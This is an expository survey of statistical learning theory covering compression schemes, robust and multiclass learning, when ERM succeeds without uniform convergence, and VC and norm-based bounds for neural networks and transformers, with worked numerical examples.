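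The dual dimension now affects only how often the learner runs robust ERM. The 2019 learner made order nᵈ calls to it, and the new one makes order d* calls, which can all run in parallel. When the adversary has at most k perturbations of each input, an earlier analysis of robust ERM required order d log(k)/ε examples, up to further logarithmic factors. Bagging needs order d/ε for any k, even infinite k. Without assuming that some function has zero robust risk, a boosted version achieves robust risk within order √(d ln²(n)/n) of the best in the class, apart from the confidence term.

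Montasser also proves that the remaining dependence on d* is unavoidable for learners that access the class only through robust ERM. For every d, there are classes with d* = 2ᵈ⁺¹ − 1 for which fewer than d* calls can leave a robust risk above 1/5 with probability at least 1/3, no matter how many examples the learner has. In the proof, two perturbations need opposite labels, but each predictor the learner has received gives both the same label. The learner therefore can't tell which should get which label, however it combines the predictors. In ordinary realizable learning, by contrast, a majority vote over three independent ERM calls attains the optimal rate.

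### Describing all the voters with unlabeled examples

Moran and Yehudayoff's scheme is large because it stores separate examples for every voter. In November 2026, Cai and colleagues, including Warmuth and Moran, found a way to describe all the voters at once. Their scheme keeps order d² log² d examples and order d log² d bits for every binary class, whatever its dual dimension.

We can assume the class is finite, because a scheme whose size depends only on d extends from finite to infinite classes. We fix an ordering of the functions in the class, then choose some sample inputs and ignore their labels. For each labeling of these inputs that the class can produce, we take the first function in the ordering that produces it as a voter. Given the fixed ordering, the inputs alone determine the voters. Ten inputs can specify up to 92 voters when the class consists of half-planes, and in general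 w inputs specify at most (w + 1)ᵈ voters by the Sauer–Shelah lemma.

The voters also need weights, which labeled examples supply. The voters start with equal weights. Each round finds the sample point where the voters that give the wrong label have the largest total weight, stores that point with its label, and reduces the weights of those voters. The rebuilding rule can replay the same rounds from the stored points. If some weighting of the N voters puts at most 1/4 of the weight on the wrong label at every sample point, then after T rounds the average of the rounds' weightings puts at most 1/4 + √(ln N/(2T)) on the wrong label at any sample point. This is below 1/2 once T exceeds 8 ln N, so the number of rounds needed grows only logarithmically with the number of voters, and 37 rounds are enough for 92 voters.

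The hard part is choosing the unlabeled inputs so that a suitable weighting exists. The inputs chosen so far divide the class into cells of functions that agree on all of them, and the first function in each cell is its voter. The construction starts with a single cell and puts all the weight on a function that is correct on the whole sample, but this function may not be the first in its cell.

Each round first moves weight toward earlier functions within each cell, while the weight on the wrong label at any sample point rises by at most a small amount δ. To decide how far to move it, Cai and colleagues use a game in which two players each choose a weighting, draw a function from the same cell, and win if theirs comes earlier. At the optimum, only the limit on errors prevents further movement. Linear programming duality then gives a probability distribution over sample points at which functions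 far apart in the ordering often disagree. Adding inputs from this distribution splits the cells, with one of two outcomes:

- If at least half of the total weight lies in cells where a single function has more than half of the cell's weight, a final batch of inputs separates each of these functions from all earlier ones in its cell. They become voters and hold more than a quarter of the total weight. At most 1/16 of the total weight is on the wrong label at any sample point, so at most a quarter of the voters' weight is.
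- Otherwise, about 2/δ more inputs raise the entropy of the cell weights by at least 1/128 of a bit, and the process continues.

The entropy can't exceed the logarithm of the number of cells, and for w inputs that logarithm is at most d log₂(w + 1). The process therefore ends after order d log d rounds. With δ of order 1/(d log d), it uses order d² log² d inputs in total.

An AI system called Cogentic, running on Google's Gemini 4 Carbon model, found the proof autonomously. Its task was to resolve the conjecture or, failing that, to find a polynomial or at least subexponential bound, and the prompt contained no hints about methods. The first scheme had size of order d¹⁶, up to logarithms, and later versions reduced the exponent to 6, 3 and finally 2. The computation cost about $344. The human authors then simplified the proof and connected it to earlier work.

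For small d, Moran and Yehudayoff's older scheme has the better guarantee. At d = 10, the constants in the new proof give a bound of more than 800 billion examples. With the constants of Hanneke and colleagues, the older scheme needs at most about 450 million, even if d* has its largest possible value of 2,047. The new bound becomes smaller than the older one at about d = 24. The scheme is also not a practical way to bound risk, since ordinary ERM on a realizable problem already has a risk of order d ln(n/d)/n.

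Cai and colleagues also deduce that for classes of functions with values in [0, 1], the square of the pseudo-dimension, up to logarithms, is enough to approximate every sample point to any accuracy. This helps only if the pseudo-dimension is finite and not too large. The table compares the bounds, omitting logarithms of the dimensions and of n.

| Task | Earlier bound | Bound in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
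| Compress a sample that a binary class fits | d · d* | d² |
| Compress for average squared loss at most α above the best | fat · fat* | fat · log³(2/α) |
| Compress to within ε at every sample point | fat · fat* | fat · fat*, or the square of the pseudo-dimension |
| Robust learning, number of examples | d · d*/ε | d/ε |
| Robust learning, calls to robust ERM | nᵈ | d*, which some classes require |

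### The linear compression conjecture

In 1995 Sally Floyd and Warmuth conjectured that every class of VC dimension d has a compression scheme of size proportional to d. *Sample Compression Schemes for Balls in Structurally Sparse Graphs* (Bourneuf, Hodor and colleagues, 2026) reports that Warmuth offered $600 for a solution. A linear size would be the best possible, because the scheme must give each of the 2ᵈ labelings of d shattered points a different encoding, and fewer than d/5 labeled examples don't provide enough codes. Some classes need at least d examples, but nobody has found a binary class that needs more than d labeled ones. Schemes that also discard the labels can need more than d examples. Dömötör Pálvölgyi and Gábor Tardos found a class with d = 2 that needs three.

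Floyd and Warmuth suggested a route to proving the conjecture by constructing compression schemes of size d for maximum classes, which produce as many labelings as the Sauer–Shelah lemma allows. Moran and Warmuth extended this to extremal classes in *Labeled compression schemes for extremal classes* (2015). These classes satisfy Pajor's inequality with equality, meaning that they produce exactly as many labelings as there are subsets they shatter. The conjecture would follow if every class of VC dimension d were contained in an extremal class whose dimension is at most a constant times d.

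In *Dual VC Dimension Obstructs Sample Compression by Embeddings* (2024), Zachary Chase, Bogdan Chornomaz and colleagues ruled this out by proving that an extremal class of VC dimension k has a dual VC dimension of at most 2k + 1. Embedding a class in a larger one can't lower its dual dimension, so the class of 1,024 functions with d* = 1,024 fits only into extremal classes of VC dimension 512 or more. In general, the required dimension can be exponential in d. The result is not evidence against the conjecture, however, since that class is easy to compress directly.

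Better bounds exist for many particular classes. Bourneuf and colleagues study balls in a graph, where a ball contains all vertices within some distance of a center. For graphs of treewidth t (a measure of how far a graph is from being a tree), they compress any sample to a size of order t log t, and the rebuilt predictor is itself a ball. Moran and Yehudayoff's theorem gives a size of order t² log t for this class, because its VC dimension and dual VC dimension are both at most of order t.

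For general classes, the conjecture is still open, with a gap between order d and order d² log² d. Almost all of the new scheme's excess over order d comes from the unlabeled inputs that specify the voters, since the labeled examples that set the voters' weights number only order d log d.

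## Checking whether learning needs uniform convergence at all

A compression scheme bounds the risk of one rebuilt predictor, while uniform convergence covers every function in the class, which is more than a learner needs. For ordinary binary classes, though, requiring uniform convergence does not change which classes are learnable. For every n, a class with infinite VC dimension shatters some set of 2n points. If these points are equally likely and labelled by fair coin tosses, a learner with n examples sees at most half of them and can only guess the other labels. Its expected risk is therefore at least 1/4, although some function in the class has risk 0. An infinite VC dimension thus rules out learning as well as uniform convergence.

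Aiyer and colleagues study bounded real-valued classes with arbitrary labels. They prove that, at each scale γ, a learner can come within γ + ε of the lowest average absolute loss in the class for every ε > 0 if and only if the largest gap between sample and true averages eventually falls below 2γ + ε for every such ε.

In other settings the equivalence can fail, sometimes for a trivial reason. *Learnability, Stability and Uniform Convergence* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and colleagues, 2010) recounts an example from Vapnik. If we add to any class one function whose loss is lower than every other function's on every possible example, ERM always returns that function, even if the other functions' average losses on the sample don't converge uniformly to their expected losses.

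### One exact label can identify the function

A less trivial example is the earlier class of functions that each encode a set in their digits. For every finite set A of positive integers, f_A is 3/4 on A and 0 elsewhere, plus the constant

c_A = ¼ × (the sum of 2⁻ᵏ over all k in A).

For A = {1, 3}, the constant is ¼(1/2 + 1/8) = 0.15625, so f_A is 0.90625 at 1 and 3 and 0.15625 everywhere else.

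The fat-shattering dimension of this class is infinite at scale 1/4, and uniform convergence fails. Suppose the true function is 0 everywhere and inputs are drawn uniformly from N integers above 100, where N is much larger than the sample size n. For any sample, let A be the set of those integers that did not appear in it. The average loss of f_A on the sample is c_A, which is less than 10⁻³⁰, but the risk of f_A is close to 3/4.

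Yet a single exact label is enough to learn. If the label at some input is 0.90625, the input must be in A, because the label is at least 3/4. Subtracting 3/4 leaves 0.15625, and four times that is 0.625, or 0.101 in binary. The ones are in positions 1 and 3, so A = {1, 3}. One example therefore rules out every other function in the class, and every ERM learner returns the one that fits. Its gap is zero. The largest gap in the class is close to 3/4, but only for functions that ERM never returns.

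The example depends on exact arithmetic. A learner that tolerates an average loss of 10⁻³⁰ on the sample may return a function with risk close to 3/4, and rounding the labels to two decimals leaves only about the first five binary digits of the code.

### The dimensions that govern exact regression

In *Optimal Learners for Realizable Regression*, Attias, Hanneke and colleagues (2023) use a class of this kind to show that finite fat-shattering dimension at every scale is sufficient but not necessary for learning from exact labels. The definition of fat-shattering contains only inequalities, so it does not account for the information in an exact value.

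Their γ-graph dimension uses that information. It is the size of the largest set of points that can be given target values so that, for every subset of the points, some function in the class misses the targets by more than γ on the subset and equals them at the other points. Every ERM learner succeeds exactly when this dimension is finite for every γ. In the example it is 1 for γ below 3/4, because any two functions in the class that agree at one point agree everywhere.

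Some ERM learners fail if the example is changed slightly, so that the constant c_A is added only on A and the function is exactly 0 elsewhere. Suppose the true function is 0 everywhere and the inputs are uniform over a million integers. After 10,000 examples, an ERM learner may return the function whose A contains all the integers missing from the sample. That function fits the sample exactly but has a risk of at least 0.74.

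Another ERM learner returns the zero function until it sees a nonzero label, which identifies A. It makes errors only if no example has fallen in A. If A has probability 0.01 or more, the probability that 300 examples all fall outside it is below 5%. So 300 examples are enough for a risk below 0.01 with 95% confidence, however many integers there are, even though the graph dimension is infinite.

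Attias and colleagues use the one-inclusion graph, which David Haussler, Nick Littlestone and Manfred Warmuth introduced for binary classes, to characterize learning by any method. Its vertices are the lists of values that the class can produce on n points. An edge joins all lists that differ only at one given point, since a learner who knows every label except that one cannot tell them apart. A prediction rule chooses one list from each edge. The one-inclusion-graph dimension is the largest n for which, on some n points, every rule makes errors larger than γ on more than a fixed fraction of the points for at least one list. This definition nearly restates what learning requires, so the dimension is hard to calculate for a given class. Attias and colleagues conjecture that a simpler dimension, adapted from multiclass learning, would also characterize learning.

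### Classification with many labels

The modified example is a multiclass problem in which a nonzero label identifies the set A. *PAC Learning with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) credits Amit Daniely and coauthors with discovering in 2011 that two ERM learners for the same multiclass problem can need very different numbers of examples.

Multiclass learning depends on the DS dimension, named after Daniely and Shai Shalev-Shwartz. A class DS-shatters n points if it contains a finite, nonempty set of labelings of those points such that, for every labeling in the set and each point, another labeling in the set differs from it only at that point. With two labels, the set must contain all 2ⁿ labelings, so the DS dimension equals the VC dimension. With more labels, far fewer than all possible labelings can suffice. In the modified example, the DS dimension is 1 because a nonzero label at one point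 fixes the labels at all the others.

In 2022 Nataly Brukhim and coauthors proved that a multiclass problem is learnable exactly when its DS dimension D is finite, even with infinitely many labels. Their sample size grew like D^1.5. Pabbaraju (2026), in *The Optimal Sample Complexity of Multiclass and List Learning*, reduced this to the optimal order (D + log(1/δ))/ε in the realizable case, with an explicit sample size of

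9.64 (D + ln(2/δ))/ε.

The proof confirms a 2014 conjecture of Daniely and Shalev-Shwartz that the density of the one-inclusion graph is at most a constant times D. The learner takes a majority vote of one-inclusion predictors, each trained on a longer initial part of the sample than the one before.

Even careful use of ERM cannot replace such a learner in general. According to *Is Efficient PAC Learning Possible with an Oracle* (2024), some classes of DS dimension 1 cannot be learned by any algorithm that has access to the class only through a finite number of ERM calls. Choosing at random among the functions that fit the data is not a general substitute either, since *The Optimal Sample Complexity of Learning Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought* (2026) gives a case in which this does worse than the optimal learner by a logarithmic factor.

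In the agnostic case a second quantity appears. The Natarajan dimension is the size of the largest set of points on which one can pick two labels per point so that the class produces every combination of them. It is never larger than the DS dimension and can be far smaller. *Sample Complexity of Agnostic Multiclass Classification* (2025) established the form of the bound, and Pabbaraju's theorem completes it. Up to logarithms, the optimal sample size is

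D/ε + (Natarajan dimension + log(1/δ))/ε².

*Optimistic Rates for Multiclass PAC Learning* (2026) explains the two terms. The DS dimension controls how much data it takes to get the correct label onto a short list, and the Natarajan dimension controls how much it takes to choose from that list. If D is 1,000 and the Natarajan dimension is 10, the two terms are about equal at ε = 0.01, and the Natarajan term is larger for any smaller ε.

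### Functions with blanks

*A Theory of PAC Learnability of Partial Concept Classes* (Alon, Hanneke and colleagues, 2021) studies binary functions that may be undefined at some inputs. For example, a half-space with a margin can be left undefined near its boundary. An undefined value counts as an error, and shattering still requires every pattern of 0s and 1s. The paper proves that a partial class is learnable exactly when its VC dimension is finite, in both the realizable and agnostic cases.

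Uniform convergence can fail even at VC dimension 0. One example is the class of all functions that output 0 on exactly half of N points and are undefined on the rest. No function outputs 1, so the class shatters nothing, and a learner that always predicts 0 needs no data. Suppose all N points are equally likely and every label is 0. For any sample of at most N/2 points, some function in the class is defined on the whole sample. Its empirical risk is 0, but its true risk is 1/2 because undefined points count as errors.

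Filling in all the blanks with 0 works for this class, but some partial classes can't be fixed by replacing them with an ordinary class. For one partial class of VC dimension 1, every ordinary class we could replace it with has some ERM learner that fails to learn the original.

*The Optimal Sample Complexity of Agnostic PAC Learning for Partial Concept Classes* (Zou, November 2026) showed that the agnostic sample size is still of order (d + log(1/δ))/ε², which removes a factor of log²(d/ε) from the earlier bound. The proof uses a version of Rademacher complexity in which a blank always contributes −1, whatever its random sign. For the class above, this complexity is at most zero, because a blank never matches a sign better than a 0 does. In a proof of uniform convergence, a blank counts as an error whose contribution can be positive or negative, so Zou's complexity can be small while the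 largest gap is 1/2. The theorem therefore bounds the risk of one learner but does not control the gaps of the other functions.

### The price of a logarithm

Uniform convergence holds for ordinary VC classes, but in the realizable case some ERM learners need the extra logarithm in its bound, as the example with 1,000 points showed. For some classes, every proper learner (one that always returns a function from the class) needs it too. *Universal rates of ERM for agnostic learning* (2025) attributes this to Haussler and colleagues and to Hans Simon.

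A small change to that example shows why. Suppose the class contains only the functions that output 1 at exactly ten of the points, so d is still 10. The true function is random, and inputs are uniform over the 990 points that it labels 0. After 4,600 examples, about 9.5 of those points have not appeared. A proper learner must output 1 at ten points, and it cannot distinguish the unseen points labelled 0 from the ten where the true function is 1. About half of its 1s therefore fall on points labelled 0, which gives a risk of about 0.005. Predicting 0 everywhere would have risk 0, but that function is not in the class.

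Majority votes avoid the problem because they need not belong to the class. Hanneke's optimal 2016 learner takes a majority vote of many ERM predictors trained on carefully chosen overlapping subsamples. Kasper Green Larsen proved in 2023 that bagging is also optimal. In *Majority-of-Three* (2024), Aden-Ali, Høgsgaard and colleagues split the sample into three blocks, ran ERM on each and took a majority vote. They proved that the vote's expected risk has the optimal order d/n and conjectured an optimal high-probability bound. Rawal and Zhivotovskiy proved that bound in *Majority-of-Three is Optimal* (2026).

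The majority vote of the three predictors is wrong only where at least two of them are wrong. Suppose the first predictor errs on a region of probability p. The second block has about np/3 points in that region, and the second predictor labels all of them correctly, so it usually errs on only a small part of the region. The region where two predictors both err is therefore much smaller than the region where either one errs.

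The constants in these bounds vary enormously. For d = 10, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.02, Rawal and Zhivotovskiy's bound requires 6.5 billion examples. Pabbaraju's formula for the vote of one-inclusion predictors, which also covers binary classes with D = d, requires 6,600, and Portier's VC bound for ERM requires 6,100. At ε = 0.001, Pabbaraju's formula requires 132,000 examples and Portier's bound 169,000, so removing the logarithm helps at a sample size one might use. But one-inclusion predictors have to go back to the training sample for every new prediction, so ERM may still be the better choice in practice.

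In the agnostic case, the remaining logarithms in ERM's bound matter only when the lowest risk in the class is small. Mathiasen and colleagues removed them in August 2026 by analyzing how well a rule predicts each label in the sample from all the others. One simple rule runs ERM on a random half of the other points and uses the result to predict the hidden label. Its expected error rate is at most L + 60√(d/n), where L is the lowest empirical risk in the class. For a more refined rule, the second term becomes 120√(dL/n) + 7202d/n.

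The proof still uses chaining to bound the Rademacher complexity, as Zou's does, so the tools behind uniform convergence remain useful even when the conclusion concerns a single predictor. The final risk bound has a constant of 2 × 10⁸, so for now it establishes the rate but doesn't give a usable numerical bound.

### Convex losses and stability

The largest separation occurs in stochastic convex optimization. The learner chooses a weight vector w of length at most 1, and each example determines a loss for every w. The loss is convex in w and changes by at most 1 per unit of distance.

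In an example from Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, each data point includes each coordinate with probability 1/2, independently, and the loss is the length of w restricted to the included coordinates. The best choice is w = 0, with loss 0. With 20 data points and 2²⁰ (about a million) coordinates, there is a 63% chance that at least one coordinate is never included. The unit vector along that coordinate has average loss 0 on the sample but expected loss 1/2, and ERM may return it.

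Adding a penalty (λ/2)‖w‖² to the average loss solves the problem. In this example, w = 0 becomes the only minimizer. In general, the penalty makes the minimizer stable, in that replacing one of the n data points changes the minimizer's loss at any point by at most 4(1 + λ)²/(λn). The same bound holds for the expected gap between risk and empirical risk, because a training point differs from a fresh one only in having influenced the minimizer. The penalty adds at most λ/2 to the expected estimation error. With 100,000 examples and λ = 0.009, that error is at most about 0.009 in any number of dimensions.

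In the example, uniform convergence fails in every ball around the origin, however small, so the penalty does not work by restricting the class to short vectors. The learner also could not fix a suitable radius in advance, because for other distributions the best vector has length 1.

*Generalization of ERM in Stochastic Convex Optimization* (Feldman, 2016) showed that ERM can fail even when the dimension is only proportional to the sample size, unlike the earlier example's million coordinates for 20 data points. The construction uses 2^(k/6) unit vectors in k dimensions, with no two closer than 60 degrees. Each data point selects a random half of them, and its loss at w is the largest inner product of w with a selected vector, or 1/2 if that is larger. The origin has loss 1/2, the smallest possible. If the sample size n is at most k/6, there is a better than even chance that some vector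 is never selected. That vector's average loss on the sample is also 1/2, so ERM can return it, but its expected loss is 3/4. With 600,000 dimensions and 100,000 examples, ERM can therefore have an estimation error of 0.25, compared with 0.009 for the penalized learner.

In Feldman's example, an ERM learner could return the origin, which is a better solution. Burla and Livni (2026), in *All ERMs Can Fail in Stochastic Convex Optimization*, constructed a problem in 6n dimensions where, with probability at least 1/2, the empirical minimizer is unique and its estimation error exceeds a constant independent of n. The same error bound holds for every vector whose empirical risk is within order n^(−3/2) of the minimum, so choosing randomly among these near-minimizers also fails.

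ERM still needs less data than uniform convergence. In k dimensions, up to logarithmic factors, uniform convergence needs order k/ε² examples, ERM needs order k/ε + 1/ε², and the best learners need order 1/ε². For k = 10,000 and ε = 0.01, ignoring constants, these are about 100 million, 1 million and 10,000 examples, respectively.

Gradient descent can be among the best or the worst learners, depending on when it stops. With n² steps of size n^(−3/2), the step size times the number of steps is √n, and the estimation error is of order 1/√n in any dimension. Burla and Livni show that once this product reaches order n^(3/2), gradient descent fits the sample so closely on some problems that its estimation error no longer shrinks with n.

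These are all worst-case constructions. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues note that uniform convergence holds in any dimension if the loss depends on w only through an inner product with bounded features, as in logistic regression.

### A guarantee for every function or for one

It helps to know who will choose the function, and when, before using a dimension bound or giving up because the dimension is infinite. Suppose a fruit buyer compares many mango classifiers on one sample and may later switch to a slightly worse one that is cheaper to run. The buyer needs every candidate's empirical risk to be reliable, which requires uniform convergence over all of them.

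If the buyer runs one fixed algorithm and uses whatever function it returns, only that function's risk matters. A stability argument or a compression scheme may bound that risk. Cai and colleagues note that compression schemes can also work for partial classes and for infinitely many labels. The simplest option is to estimate the risk on held-out examples, which works whatever the dimension of the class.

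## Testing the bounds on neural networks and language models

We can measure a neural network's risk on a held-out set, but that doesn't explain why the risk is often low when the network has far more weights than training examples. Uniform convergence would explain it if the class of functions the network can compute were small enough. The VC dimension of the most common kinds of network is known well enough to check whether the class is that small.

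### Twenty-five million weights in fifty layers

A neural network consists of layers of units. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the outputs of earlier units, adds an offset and applies a fixed function to the result, z. The most common choice is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which outputs max(0, z). Training adjusts the weights and offsets, and each setting of them gives one function in the class.

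*Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks* (Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues, 2017) proves that a ReLU network with W weights in L layers has a VC dimension of order at most WL log W, and that some such networks reach order WL log(W/L). For a network with 25 million weights and 50 layers, WL log₂ W is about 3 × 10¹⁰. ImageNet, a standard collection of labeled photographs, has about 1.3 million training images. The VC inequality gives no useful bound with so few examples, even if the images have only yes-or-no labels.

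The proof of the upper bound extends the method of counting cells for half-spaces. The inputs are fixed and the weights vary. Each first-layer unit switches on or off as the weights cross a boundary, and these boundaries divide the space of weights into regions. Inside one region the layer's outputs are polynomials in the weights, so the next layer's units switch where polynomials change sign, which divides the region further. A theorem of Hugh Warren limits the number of regions that m polynomials of degree D in W variables can create to about (mD/W)ᵂ, up to a constant inside the parentheses. Each of the L layers multiplies the bound by a factor of this form, so the bound on the logarithm of the number of labelings is of order WL times a logarithm.

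A tighter upper bound on the VC dimension would not help, because the lower bound is also far above the number of images. The proof of the lower bound constructs a network that stores labels in the digits of its weights. Each input is a pair (j, i), and the network has one weight aⱼ for each j. The i-th binary digit of aⱼ is the desired label of the pair (j, i). The first layer selects aⱼ, and later layers remove its digits a few at a time until they reach the i-th. Since the digits can be chosen freely, the network shatters the set of all pairs. The sine class used a similar code with a single parameter. By Bartlett and colleagues' exact count of layers and weights, a network with 48 layers and 25 million weights shatters about 2.7 billion points, 2,000 times the number of ImageNet images.

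That network needs weights with 117 binary digits. If the computer stores 32 bits per weight, the class is finite and its VC dimension is at most 32W, or 800 million, which is still about 600 times the number of images. Using the pseudo-dimension instead doesn't change this figure, since it equals the VC dimension for these networks.

### Transformers

Language models use a different architecture, the transformer, which takes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. Its attention layers let each position collect information from other positions, with weights that depend on how well the contents of the two positions match.

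*Tight Sample Complexity of Transformers* (Yang, Srebro and Li, 2026) studies hard attention, in which each position attends only to the best match. For input length T, it proves an upper bound of order WL log(TW) and a lower bound of order WL log(TW/L). The upper bound depends on T because each attention unit compares the scores of about T² pairs for each of T positions. These comparisons add about T³ boundaries in the space of weights, but this number enters the bound only through its logarithm.

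GPT-2 Small, a 2019 language model, has about 124 million weights (W) in 12 layers (L) and reads up to 1,024 tokens (T). For a hard-attention transformer of that size, WL log₂(TW) is about 5.5 × 10¹⁰. GPT-2's training text had about eight million documents. Extending the input to a million tokens would raise WL log₂(TW) by only about a quarter.

Many language models write out intermediate steps before they answer. Yang and colleagues find that if the training data include every step, the number of examples needed in the realizable case is of order WL log((T + T′)W)/ε, where T′ is the number of steps. In theory, a long chain of steps therefore requires few extra examples, although the factor WL remains.

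Practical transformers use softmax attention, which weights each position in proportion to the exponential of its score. Warren's theorem doesn't cover exponentials. *Approximation Bounds for Transformer Networks with Application to Regression* (2025) bounds the VC dimension through the number of arithmetic operations the network performs. In *VC Dimension and Expressivity of Real-Valued Transformers*, Dooley, Yang and colleagues (2026) use a theorem of Askold Khovanskii on equations with exponentials. For a fixed architecture and T positions, their upper bound is of order T⁴, because attention involves about T² exponentials, one for each pair of positions, and the logarithm of Khovanskii's bound grows with the square of their number.

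Their lower bound is only of order T. One of their transformers can compute every function of a string of 0s and 1s that depends only on the number of 1s, if the learner may choose how the network encodes positions. A string of length T can contain from 0 to T ones, so the transformer shatters T + 1 strings, one for each count. The true growth for softmax attention is therefore between T and T⁴. Functions that depend only on how often each of six symbols occurs can shatter about T⁵/120 strings, which exceeds the upper bound when T is large, so no single transformer architecture can compute all of them on long inputs.

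### Fitting random labels

A class can contain complicated functions that training never reaches. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, tested whether training reaches such functions on CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 training images in ten categories. They trained several networks on the true labels, then replaced every label with a random one and trained again with the same settings. The table gives their results without weight decay (a penalty on large weights) or randomly cropped images.

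| Network | Weights | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
| AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Three hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 52.39% | 100% | 10.48% |
| One hidden layer | 1,209,866 | 50.51% | 99.34% | 10.61% |

Random labels are unrelated to the inputs, so test accuracy drops to the level of guessing. But the networks fit the random training labels almost perfectly, and training took only a small constant factor longer than with the true labels. On ImageNet, a larger network fit 95.2% of about a million random labels from 1,000 categories.

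A binary class that fits random signs perfectly has Rademacher complexity 1, so the bound on the expected gap is 2, which is vacuous. Zhang and colleagues also show that a ReLU network with one hidden layer and 2n + k weights can fit any labels on n distinct inputs in k dimensions. The network projects the inputs onto a line where no two coincide, and uses n units to build a function that bends between neighboring points. For CIFAR-10 this takes about 103,000 weights.

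Regularization, meaning techniques that discourage complicated solutions, does not explain the good results on true labels. With both weight decay and random cropping, the small Inception network reached 89.05% on new images, only about three points more than without them. The Inception network could still fit random labels with weight decay, though AlexNet could not.

Sterkenburg and colleagues explain why the experiment rules out the idea that training effectively searches only a simple class. If it did, the gap between risk and empirical risk would be small, and since random labels force a high risk, the training error would have to be high as well, but it was almost zero. The same algorithm may still reach only simple functions when the labels are real, so a bound that depends on the learned weights could be small for real labels and large for random ones.

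### Bounds that use the size of the weights

Limiting the length of the weight vector gave a useful margin bound for linear functions in any number of dimensions. In 1998 Peter Bartlett bounded the fat-shattering dimension of networks with smooth, S-shaped units in terms of the sum of the absolute weights at each unit, regardless of the number of units. Zhang and colleagues note that this bound does not apply to ReLU networks.

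Bartlett, Dylan Foster and Matus Telgarsky published a bound for ReLU networks in 2017. Let sₖ be the spectral norm of layer k, the largest factor by which the layer can stretch an input. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the error rate exceeds the fraction of training examples with margin below ρ by at most

(b / (ρ√n)) × s₁s₂ ⋯ s_L × D,

where b is the largest input length and D measures how far the weights have moved from their starting values. The product of the norms limits how much the whole network can magnify a change in its input. It doesn't depend on the number of weights directly, but it grows quickly with depth. Fifty layers with norm 2 have a product of about 10¹⁵. Norm bounds for transformers have similar problems. Yang and colleagues describe one that is independent of the input length but exponential in the depth.

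Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, measured how bounds that depend on a network's weights change with the sample size n. They trained networks with five layers of 1,024 units to recognize handwritten digits, updating the weights after each example, until 99% of the training examples had a margin of at least 10. The test error fell like n^(−0.43), but the bounds grew at least like n^0.68, because training on more examples moved the weights farther and made the spectral norms larger. At these rates, 16 times as much data makes the test error 3.3 times lower and the bounds at least 6.6 times higher. A VC bound, though large, always shrinks as n grows. The weight-dependent bounds scaled better with n when each update used many examples.

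### Do complexity measures predict the gap?

Even a vacuous bound might predict which of two networks will do better on new data. *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues, 2019) compares over 40 complexity measures by training more than 10,000 image classifiers. The classifiers varied in seven settings, including depth, width and learning rate, and each run stopped at the same training loss.

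Their score compares how the networks rank by complexity with how they rank by the gap between test and training error. It is 1 if the rankings agree completely, −1 if they are opposite and about 0 if they are unrelated. A measure can score well by accident. For example, one that captures only the depth of the network scores 0.362 overall, although it gives no information about networks of equal depth. The researchers therefore also compared networks that differ in one setting at a time and averaged the scores over all seven settings, which reduces the depth measure's score to 0.11.

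The product of spectral norms had a strong negative correlation with the gap, so networks with larger bounds tended to generalize better. The best measures were based on sharpness, which is how much the training loss rises when the weights change slightly. PAC-Bayes bounds use a related idea and apply to a network with randomly perturbed weights. Their complexity term is the divergence between the distribution of these weights and a distribution chosen before seeing the data. If the loss stays low under large perturbations, the weights can be less precise, which makes this term smaller.

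The follow-up paper *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (2020) separates two uses of generalization measures. Some experiments test whether a measure predicts which of two networks has the smaller generalization gap, and others test whether it predicts the size of the gap. Any increasing transformation of a measure leaves its ranking of networks unchanged, so a measure can rank networks perfectly and still be useless as a numerical bound.

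In *Position*, Zhang and Louis (2025) found that many measures also react to changes that hardly matter. They trained a 50-layer network on small images of clothing and computed its path norm, which adds up products of weights along all paths through the network. With one common training method, the path norm started near 10⁵ and fell steadily as the sample grew, while with another it was near 0.1 and did not consistently rise or fall. The test errors were similar. In networks whose layers normalize their inputs, one can increase the weights by orders of magnitude without changing any prediction.

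A well-regarded PAC-Bayes measure was much more stable, but it gave nearly the same values for handwritten digits, clothing and the much harder CIFAR-10 images. The best alternative in Zhang and Louis's tests depends on the probability that random weights produce a function that fits the training set. It tracked the difficulty of the data and the effect of sample size, but it cannot distinguish between training methods. Zhang and Louis acknowledge the objection that the training method can affect how well a network generalizes, so a good measure should reflect it. They criticize measures that change drastically while the predictions and test error stay almost the same.

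### A class of good functions without uniform convergence

Norm bounds may fail only because they cover too many functions. Nagarajan and Kolter therefore considered the smallest class to which uniform convergence could apply, the functions that training returns on typical samples from one distribution. They constructed a problem in which even this class gives a nearly vacuous bound.

Each input has a short signal part and a long noise part. For label y = ±1, the signal is 2yu, where u is a fixed vector of length 1/√n. The noise has D independent Gaussian coordinates, each with variance 32/D, so its squared length is close to 32. The learner is a linear classifier that starts with zero weights and takes one gradient step per example, which adds yx to the weights. After n examples, the signal weights are 2nu, and the noise weights are the sum of the training noise vectors, each multiplied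 by its label.

With n = 1,000 and D = 1,000,000, the signal contributes 4 to the margin on a new example, and the noise contributes a random amount with standard deviation of about 1. The classifier errs only if the noise contribution is below −4, which happens with probability about 0.00004. On a training example, the weights also contain a copy of that example's noise, which adds about 32, so the margin is about 36.

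If we reverse the noise part of every training example and keep the signal and label, the signal still contributes 4 to the margin, but the noise contributes about −32. The margin is then about −28, so the classifier gets every example wrong. Because Gaussian noise is symmetric, this reversed sample is just as likely as the original.

Uniform convergence must hold for all functions in the class on the same typical samples. Suppose we discard the worst 5% of samples. The original and reversed samples have the same distribution, so we keep both with probability at least 90%. The class therefore contains a function whose risk is 0.00004 but whose empirical risk is 1 on one of the remaining samples. The largest gap between risk and empirical risk is almost 1, although practically every function in the class has very low risk.

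In this example the empirical risk overestimates the risk, which is harmless if the concern is underestimating it. A bound only on how far the risk exceeds the empirical risk would avoid the problem. But Nagarajan and Kolter point out that existing techniques bound the gap in both directions, and they prove that PAC-Bayes bounds, though usually stated in one direction, are nearly vacuous here too.

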